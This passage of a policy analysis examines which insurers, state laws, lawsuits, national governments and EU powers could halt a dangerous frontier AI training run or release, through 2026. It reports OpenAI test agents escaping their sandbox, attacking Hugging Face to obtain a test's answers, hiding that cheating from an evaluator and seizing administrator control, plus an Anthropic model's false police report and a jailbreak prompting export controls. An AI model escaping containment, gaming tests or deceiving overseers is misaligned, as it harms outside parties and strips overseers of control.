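Directors and officers (D&O) insurance pays for lawsuits against a company's leaders, so insurers have a reason to watch reckless founders closely. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout this market for their book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). They found that insurers consider a company's governance when they set the price, but do almost nothing to monitor or improve it afterwards.

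Elon Musk has shown how a founder can do without D&O insurers. Tesla decided not to renew its policy for 2019–20 because the premiums were too high, and Musk agreed to provide similar cover himself for a year, up to a total of $100 million. Since 2022, Delaware has also let companies insure their directors through a captive, an insurer the company owns, though not for deliberate fraud or knowing violations of the law.

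Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because it also covers a fast-changing technology. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still can't check customers' security well enough to discipline them, so they mostly price the risk. LawAI, a research institute, blames part of the difficulty on missing data, since companies did not have to report most attacks. It expects AI insurers to have at least as much trouble.

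Nuclear power is the best evidence that insurers can act as regulators. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a large American reactor can't operate without liability cover. The operator must buy $500 million of cover for each site, which a pool of private insurers provides. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to pay for anything beyond it.

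The pool's engineers inspect the plants, and the results affect what operators pay. Operators also have a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for an accident at another operator's plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects and grades every plant.

It is hard to tell how much of the industry's later safety record is due to insurance, because a federal regulator also licenses and inspects the reactors. The insurers get much of their power from that regulator, which can shut down a plant that is uninsured. A reactor is also easier to inspect than an AI model, because it stays in one place for decades, while a lab can change a model substantially within weeks.

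### Proposals for compulsory AI insurance

Some researchers want a similar rule for AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that liability alone will not make labs careful enough, because a lab cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would make the lab pay for some of that risk in advance, through premiums.

The paper admits that insurers often do little to prevent losses. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, and customers may resent its advice and move to a rival. But the risks from AI are so large that insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money, as they did for nuclear power. A pool would have no rivals, so the paper expects it to study how disasters happen, monitor the labs and lobby for stricter rules. A founder would also have nowhere else to buy cover.

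*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring developers to carry a large amount of insurance against specific catastrophic risks. They could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. Otherwise, a founder could meet it by moving money between company accounts, and nobody outside the lab would have a reason to check its safety.

The most common objection is that insurers can't price the risk, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests copying the US government's terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. This could produce useful estimates of the damage, but an insurer also needs to know how likely the event is, and well-informed people's estimates for AI differ by at least a factor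 of 100. For $10 billion of cover, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 implies an expected loss of $1 million a year, while a chance of one in 100 implies $100 million.

CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on one that collects aviation safety reports. Records of near misses, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, could help insurers estimate probabilities. The example of nuclear insurance also partly answers the objection, because insurers started with almost no record of commercial reactor accidents. But they offered only $60 million of cover at first, and the government promised another $500 million.

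A compulsory scheme for AI would probably need a government guarantee too. If no insurer would sell the required cover, the law would amount to a ban on training frontier models. Legislators who wanted to avoid that would have to promise public money for the largest losses. This would again cap the insurers' losses, and they would have little reason to care about losses above the cap.

Liability insurers also pay only for harm that a lab is liable for, so they have no reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace to a lab. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists as weak points harms that are widely spread, slow to appear or hard to link to a cause. If terrorists designed a pathogen with an open-weight model, for example, investigators might never learn which model they had used. Premiums also wouldn't reflect the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

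### A lab with cash and no product

Under current rules, insurers would have very little influence over a lab like Safe Superintelligence, which has no product. Such a lab has few or no customers to require that it carry liability insurance, and little chance of being sued by an injured user. If it has enough cash, it also doesn't need a lender, who might require insurance. Its outside directors might refuse to serve without directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, but the founder could use a captive (an insurer the lab owns), cover them personally as Musk did, or find other directors.

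A compulsory insurance law would change this only if it applied early enough in a model's development. If it applied only to companies that sell AI services or earn a certain revenue, a lab could train a dangerous model, use it internally and publish its parameters without needing cover. A law that required cover before any training run above a certain size would affect every lab planning such a run, however rich its founder.

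The insurers could then veto the start of a run. To stop one that became dangerous partway through, they would also need the right to suspend cover immediately, and the law would have to require the lab to halt as soon as they did. Like investors with a safety covenant, they would need their own evaluators inside the lab.

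## What can California, New York and Illinois order a lab to do?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that makes labs publish information about their safety practices and lets the state fine a large lab that breaks its own published rules. None of these laws expressly lets an official stop a dangerous training run or release. But states also have older, more general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used to sue OpenAI in November 2026.

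### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

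| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report on a new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions | Every frontier developer | Before or at release |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Every frontier developer | 15 days after discovering it |
| Tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | 24 hours |
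| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | At all times |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year |
| Add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the release report | Large frontier developers | Before or at release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses |

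Labs must report only four kinds of incident. The first two are when someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, and when the lab loses control of a model, but each counts only if a person is hurt or killed as a result. The third is when a catastrophe happens. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke deception. Only the fourth kind can trigger a report before the model has done serious harm.

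Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller labs have the first four duties in the table, but the act sets no fine for neglecting them.

A lab doesn't need a licence or anyone's approval to train or release a model. It can publish the release report with the model, which leaves the state no time to object before release. California's Office of Emergency Services can read incident reports, pass them to other agencies and publish an anonymous yearly summary, but the act does not let it order a lab to act on them. The act provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

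In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes its replacement, SB 53, as "very light-touch". To satisfy opponents, legislators removed the bill's requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made labs' assessments of internal use confidential.

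### The same lab with and without rich affiliates

Suppose a founder-controlled lab with almost no revenue trains a model above the threshold and uses it only internally, to speed up its own research. The lab became a frontier developer under SB 53 when it started the run, so it must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't have to write a safety framework or tell the state how it uses the model. It also doesn't have to publish a release report, because the act counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. If the lab hides an incident, the attorney general can't fine it under the act.

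Suppose the lab's founder also controls a carmaker that had $2 billion in revenue last year. The act defines affiliates as companies under common control, so the carmaker's revenue probably counts as the lab's. If so, the lab must publish a framework that covers internal use, follow it, and send the state its risk summaries. It can be fined if it doesn't. It still doesn't need anyone's permission to start the training run, continue it or use the model.

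Founder control can therefore bring a lab under the stricter rules. xAI, for example, has to count the revenue of its owner, SpaceX. An ordinary investment has no such effect, so Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence would matter only if it gave Nvidia control. A lab with no affiliates that first passes $500 million in revenue in 2026 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2027, and by then it may have finished several training runs.

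### Turning a promise to pause into a legal duty

SB 53 leaves each lab to decide, in its own framework, how dangerous a model must be before the lab has to stop. But if a large lab writes in its framework that it will halt training when a model reaches its "Critical" level, the act requires it to keep that promise. If the attorney general could prove that the lab kept training anyway, they could ask a court for a penalty.

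A founder can avoid being held to a promise by changing it. Suppose tests on March 1 show that a model has reached the Critical level, with three weeks of training left. On March 2 the founder deletes the promise and lets the run continue. The act gives the lab 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so the public might not learn of the change until April 1, ten days after the run would have finished.

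The attorney general could argue that the published framework binds the lab until it publishes a new one. Otherwise the published framework would contain a promise the lab had already dropped, which might break the rule against misleading statements about compliance. This seems the better reading of a law meant to inform the public, but a court might disagree. Even if the attorney general won, the founder could avoid the problem next time by publishing the change a few minutes before acting on it.

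The penalty is also tiny for a lab that spends billions of dollars a year on computing. The act does not say whether each day of a forbidden run counts as a separate violation. If it does, penalties for a three-month run could total about $90 million, which a well-funded lab might still accept.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that both states use the same core template as California. The table compares the enacted versions, based on the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence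 Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
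| Report of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Filing needed to develop a model in the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
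| Official power to halt a dangerous model | None | None | None |

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists only the lab's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it on safety grounds. A lab that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its share of the regulator's costs.

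New York's law originally came closer to giving the state a veto. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment repealed that ban before it took effect. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Summaries written before the amendment can therefore be badly misleading.

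A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. It can write rules and demand more reports than the act lists, so it could learn about dangerous models earlier than California does. But it can make rules only to carry out the act and collect information, so a rule forbidding releases would probably exceed its power. The act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a London lab such as Ineffable Intelligence could avoid it by keeping its model out of the state.

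Illinois adds the strongest check on whether labs keep their promises, an independent audit. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the lab, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets whatever material the work reasonably requires, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The lab must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

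A yearly audit would make it harder for a founder to secretly ignore the lab's framework. But the auditor checks whether the lab followed its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. The auditor also could fail to discover a three-month training run until long after it ended, and has no power to interrupt one.

All three legislatures chose not to give anyone the power to order a temporary halt. There is a reasonable argument for starting with transparency rules, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) says suit a technology that changes faster than detailed regulations can follow. A legislature that wrote a fixed list of dangerous capabilities in 2025 would probably have needed to rewrite it by now. But a legislature could leave the technical standards flexible and still give someone the power to order a halt.

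### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its experimental models can hack by running them as agents in closed environments, or sandboxes. It removes some of the safeguards that its public models have, so the sandbox has to contain the experimental models.

In July 2026, about 700 agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents reached five of Hugging Face's customers' datasets. OpenAI told California that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

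According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI's agents also got into a foreign government's database of health information and took administrator-level control of critical systems at OpenAI itself. The company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 cases, Xinhua reports.

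OpenAI published its own account on August 26. The company said the July attack had not affected its products or customers' data, and that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests $1 billion in damage, so the attack would count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The models did try to hide their cheating from an evaluator. OpenAI could invoke the exception for deception during a test designed to provoke it, but this test seems to have been designed to measure hacking. The state has a decent argument that OpenAI had to report the attack, though a law on frontier AI ought to cover an event like this more clearly.

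### California's lawsuit

State officials reacted within weeks. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and on September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If he is right, even an official with a legal right to demand evidence can spend weeks without learning how many dangerous incidents a lab has had.

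On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its commercial company in San Francisco Superior Court. He already had an agreement with the nonprofit about its safety committee, but the complaint's title page cites neither that agreement nor SB 53. It cites two general laws:

- **The Unfair Competition Law** forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure, closely monitored tests while it ignored signs that agents were escaping.
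- **Public nuisance law** covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta alleges that unsafe tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

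The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control and held both defendants responsible for each, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading message separately, which led to a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson in a case about surgical mesh.

The court orders could matter more than the money. Bonta's main complaint is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. A judge who agreed could forbid such tests until OpenAI had fixed the sandbox and shown that its monitoring worked. That order would stop work inside the lab, before any release. The judge might instead only order OpenAI to improve its security while the tests continued.

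The case has barely started. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published on November 23, mentions no ruling and no request for a temporary order. Without such an order, OpenAI can keep training and testing until the court decides the case or the two sides settle.

Florida had already used similar laws against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. The state's attorney general also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. A founder who can ignore a fine on the company may take a personal judgment more seriously.

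### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same court, seeking a much broader order that would halt further development of their models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies only on that law and seeks an injunction, not money. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

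The groups base much of their case on the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The groups argue that the companies don't understand their systems, have no reliable way to control them, and build stronger ones anyway. They also cite recent incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

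Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs like these can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test if it spent its own resources responding to the practice, which may help the groups. They would still have to persuade a judge that developing frontier AI is an unfair business practice in itself, although no statute forbids it and three states recently wrote laws on the assumption that it will continue.

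California judges can also decline to grant an injunction under this law if it would draw them into complex economic policy. Deciding whether five companies may build more capable AI is a clear example. The groups could lose even with good evidence of danger, because a judge may think a legislature should decide the question.

### Can general laws supply the missing power?

Judges can stop companies under general laws, though not under the AI statutes. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a judge can forbid a practice that a company is only planning, so the state need not wait for a disaster. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so if a lab broke its own framework, Attorney General Bonta could probably treat that as an unlawful business practice and ask for an injunction as well as the $1 million penalty. The founder's voting control could not override the injunction, and a founder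 who knowingly disobeyed it could face fines or jail for contempt.

California's case against Uber and Lyft shows how long a state can take to get a court order against a company. In May 2020, the attorney general and three cities sued the companies for treating their drivers as contractors, which the state said broke a new employment law. After 97 days, a judge ordered the companies to stop while the case continued. An appeals court suspended the order ten days later and upheld it in October. In November, before the order took effect, voters approved a measure, funded by the companies, that exempted them from the law.

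This first order took 97 days, long enough for a lab to finish a three-month training run. The state also had a statute that made the companies' practice illegal, but Bonta has none that forbids training a dangerous model. A judge can grant an emergency order within days. If the state shows it will probably win, California courts presume that the public's interest outweighs the defendant's. The lab can rebut that presumption by proving that a halt would do it grave harm, and an idle data centre can cost billions.

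Nuisance cases can take far longer. Local governments in California sued paint makers in 2000 over lead paint in old homes and settled for $305 million in 2019. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of lawful products.

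OpenAI's tests fit nuisance law better than opioid sales do. OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems, and their attacks spread to others on the internet, much as a factory's fumes might spread to nearby houses. An open-weight release is closer to selling a product, since other people decide what to do with it. A lab could also argue that publishing a model's parameters is speech, which American courts very rarely forbid in advance. The state may therefore have a stronger case against careless testing, which a lab can still stop, than against a release, which it can't reverse.

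These general laws have no revenue threshold, so they also apply to the lab with no revenue and no released model. But somebody has to tell the state about the danger. Bonta could investigate OpenAI because Hugging Face noticed the attack. If a lab trained a dangerous model that had not yet attacked anyone, his best source would probably be an employee, who would have to come forward early enough for a judge to act.

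## Can national governments or the European Union block a model?

In June 2026 the United States government got a newly released AI model taken offline within hours, and the founders' votes made no difference. The European Union has had the power to withdraw models since August. Both powers apply mainly to models already released, and neither gives officials a clear way to halt a dangerous training run. A bill before the US Congress would give US officials one.

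| Power | Training run | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No clear power | No | Yes, but only on the EU market |
| US export controls | Only by barring foreign staff | Only by barring foreign staff | Yes, for foreign users |
| US defence procurement | No | No | Only use by the military and its contractors |
| US and British government testing | No | No | No, because labs take part voluntarily |
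| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Apparently not | Perhaps | Yes, if a judge agrees |
| China's registration rules | No | No | Yes, before the public gets access |

### Withdrawing a model from the EU market

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as a risk specific to highly capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, through their reach or through harm to, for example, public safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A lab can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

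The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another:

1. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents, such as technical descriptions and summaries of the training data.
2. Under Article 92, it can test the model itself, using independent experts and, if necessary, the source code.
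3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the lab follow the rules, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission may not need to take all three steps. In the official text of *Article 93*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, only a request to reduce a systemic risk depends on an earlier evaluation. Read literally, the article would let the Commission request a withdrawal without an evaluation whenever that was "necessary and appropriate". The lab would still have the procedural rights in the EU's product rules, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

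A lab that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with less than €500 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Google's parent company would be more than €9 billion.

The Commission is not known to have used Article 93 against any model yet. Its record with large online platforms suggests it may open cases quickly but finish them slowly. It began proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers in 2023, but did not fine the company until December 2025. Christoph also warned that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small. This year's package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, left Article 93 unchanged.

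The Commission has very little power over a model that a lab trains abroad and never offers in the EU. Article 93 covers supply on the EU market, whether paid or free, and the Act exempts research and development done before a model is put on the market. If a lab in Texas trained a model and used it only for its own research, the Commission would have nothing to withdraw from the EU market. For the same reason, it probably could not have used Article 93 to stop the internal tests that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

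### The order that took Fable offline

American officials have no general power to approve or stop AI models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for labs that volunteer, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes an executive order that also set up voluntary testing before release, led by the National Security Agency. A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but generally needs a statute to impose duties on a private company.

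On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a US government order under export control law to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Fortune (2026) reported just after midnight that they were offline.

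The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the likely basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company by letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).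 Outsiders can't judge who was right without seeing the evidence.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed. The previous week, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. OpenAI had good reason to agree after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic.

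No other outsider is known to have stopped a leading lab's model this quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The June order is a clear exception, and it would have worked as well against a founder who fully controlled the board.

But the order came days after Fable's release, even though the US government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the release. An order that late would not have stopped an open-weight release, and export rules generally exempt software that a company has already published.

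Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping work inside a lab, because Anthropic's American employees could presumably have kept using the models and training new ones. An order like this could still badly disrupt a training run at a lab with many foreign researchers.

The president also has emergency powers, but they don't fit the problem well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The president might use it to cut off a lab's foreign investors or customers, but an American lab training a model on its own chips may not need either.

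### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The government is also a large customer, and in February 2026 the Defense Department used that position against Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of military work. The news site AInauten reported that the designation followed Anthropic's restrictions on how military customers could use its models, and that Anthropic sued, alleging a violation of its constitutional rights. One senator began drafting a bill to write the company's limits on autonomous weapons into law, and another introduced a bill against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

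The designation put Anthropic's revenue and reputation at risk but did not stop it from training or releasing models, and Fable came out four months later. A lab with no military customers would have even less to lose from such a designation.

The dispute shows the risk of relying on federal pressure for safety, because the government was punishing a lab for having too many restrictions. Four months later it punished the same lab because its safeguards were supposedly too weak. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. A founder who expects such treatment may put more effort into pleasing officials than into making models safer.

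### Two ways to give Washington a veto

The main frontier AI bill in Congress would replace these improvised methods with a power to stop dangerous models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The table compares the text of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Anthropic's draft as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

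| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What they can stop | Development, release and internal use | Release or use |
| How much harm must be imminent | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| When the lab must stop | On receiving the order | When the judge rules against it |
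| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Need only register |
| Can other federal officials step in? | No | No |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before finishing a technical assessment, and without warning the lab if the danger was too urgent to allow it. The order would last up to 45 days. The lab could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but no court could suspend the order during that time unless the lab raised a constitutional claim. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it as long as the danger remained.

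A lab that disobeyed the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, or up to $450 million over 45 days, which the richest labs could afford. But anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

Safety advocates say Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that it sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering labs the easiest checks at the lowest price. Both bills would let labs pay their own evaluators, which makes licensing more important.

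According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" and said they came from a framework it had promoted since June. There is a decent argument for involving a judge. The government had just shut down Anthropic's best model with a secret order, based on evidence the company considered trivial. A judge would make officials produce their evidence and would make it harder for them to punish a lab for political reasons.

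However, requiring a court's approval first is risky for open-weight releases. Under Anthropic's draft, a lab could publish a model's parameters while the government was still preparing its case, unless a judge granted an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would make the lab wait while the two sides argued. A mistaken 45-day delay could be expensive, but the lab could still release the model afterwards. Congress could address both concerns by letting the Secretary stop a model immediately and requiring a judge to review the order within, say, ten days.

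Anthropic's June framework may cover labs with little revenue better than the FRONTIER Act. The Act's emergency orders could apply to any developer of a frontier model, but it requires licensed evaluators only at labs with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence are almost certainly too small to meet those thresholds. Anthropic's framework would cover companies with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A rich lab with no product could therefore qualify through its research spending, if the draft bill keeps that threshold.

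Both bills also work only if the Commerce Department wants to act. If the Secretary trusted the founder, or thought a delay would harm the country too much, no other federal official could stop the model on the same grounds. The "imminent" standard is also hard to meet. Researchers might fear that a training run will produce an uncontrollable model in two months, but struggle to prove it before the model exists.

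Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described a separate Senate bill, then still in preparation, as the only one with a real chance before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic have since put that bill on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk.

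### What would happen to the state laws?

Both bills would override state rules on AI safety disclosures, outside evaluation and incident reports. These rules make up most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require. The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from requiring labs to get approval before training or releasing a model.

In return, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and enforce the federal rules. They could ask a court to order a lab to comply and seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Labs would have to publish and follow a safety framework once they reached $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Some newer founder-controlled labs could reach those thresholds well before California's, which is $500 million in annual revenue.

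The FRONTIER Act would not affect general laws that don't target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it could probably continue.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. President Trump still wants a federal law to replace the states' rules. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Congress should not block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). After critics attacked its own draft, the company admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

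The trade's value depends mostly on the emergency power. If Congress removed that power during negotiations, the states would give up their laws, and their freedom to write stricter ones, for a federal version that still couldn't stop a model.

### China's licence and Britain's voluntary test

China requires something close to a licence. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules call this a filing, but the company cannot lawfully launch unless the regulator accepts it. The assessment focuses on the model's output, especially banned political content, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in other ways. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

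Britain relies on labs to cooperate. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a release. If the London lab Ineffable Intelligence declined to take part in testing, the institute could do little except object.

### How would a government learn of a secret run?

No power in force today would reliably alert a government to a training run that a lab wanted to hide. The EU's notification rule comes closest. A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, and because labs plan their computing in advance, the notice could arrive before training ends. But the rule applies only to labs that put their models on the EU market.

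The United States used to have a broader rule. In 2023 President Biden ordered labs to report very large training runs, using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The FRONTIER Act would restore some of this information. Labs above the $50 million revenue threshold would have to register before developing a frontier model, and normally report every three months on the risks of using their models internally. Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, would have to report within 72 hours if it lost control of a model. Unlike California's law, the bill would require this report even if no one was hurt, so it would clearly cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

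The bill would also let any member of the public confidentially report such an incident to the Commerce Department. This could help employees who don't trust their founder, but the bill defines an incident as something that has already gone wrong, such as a theft of the model or a loss of control. An employee who thought a secret training run was about to produce a dangerous model would not yet have an incident to report.

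## What do private labs disclose, and how can outsiders check it?

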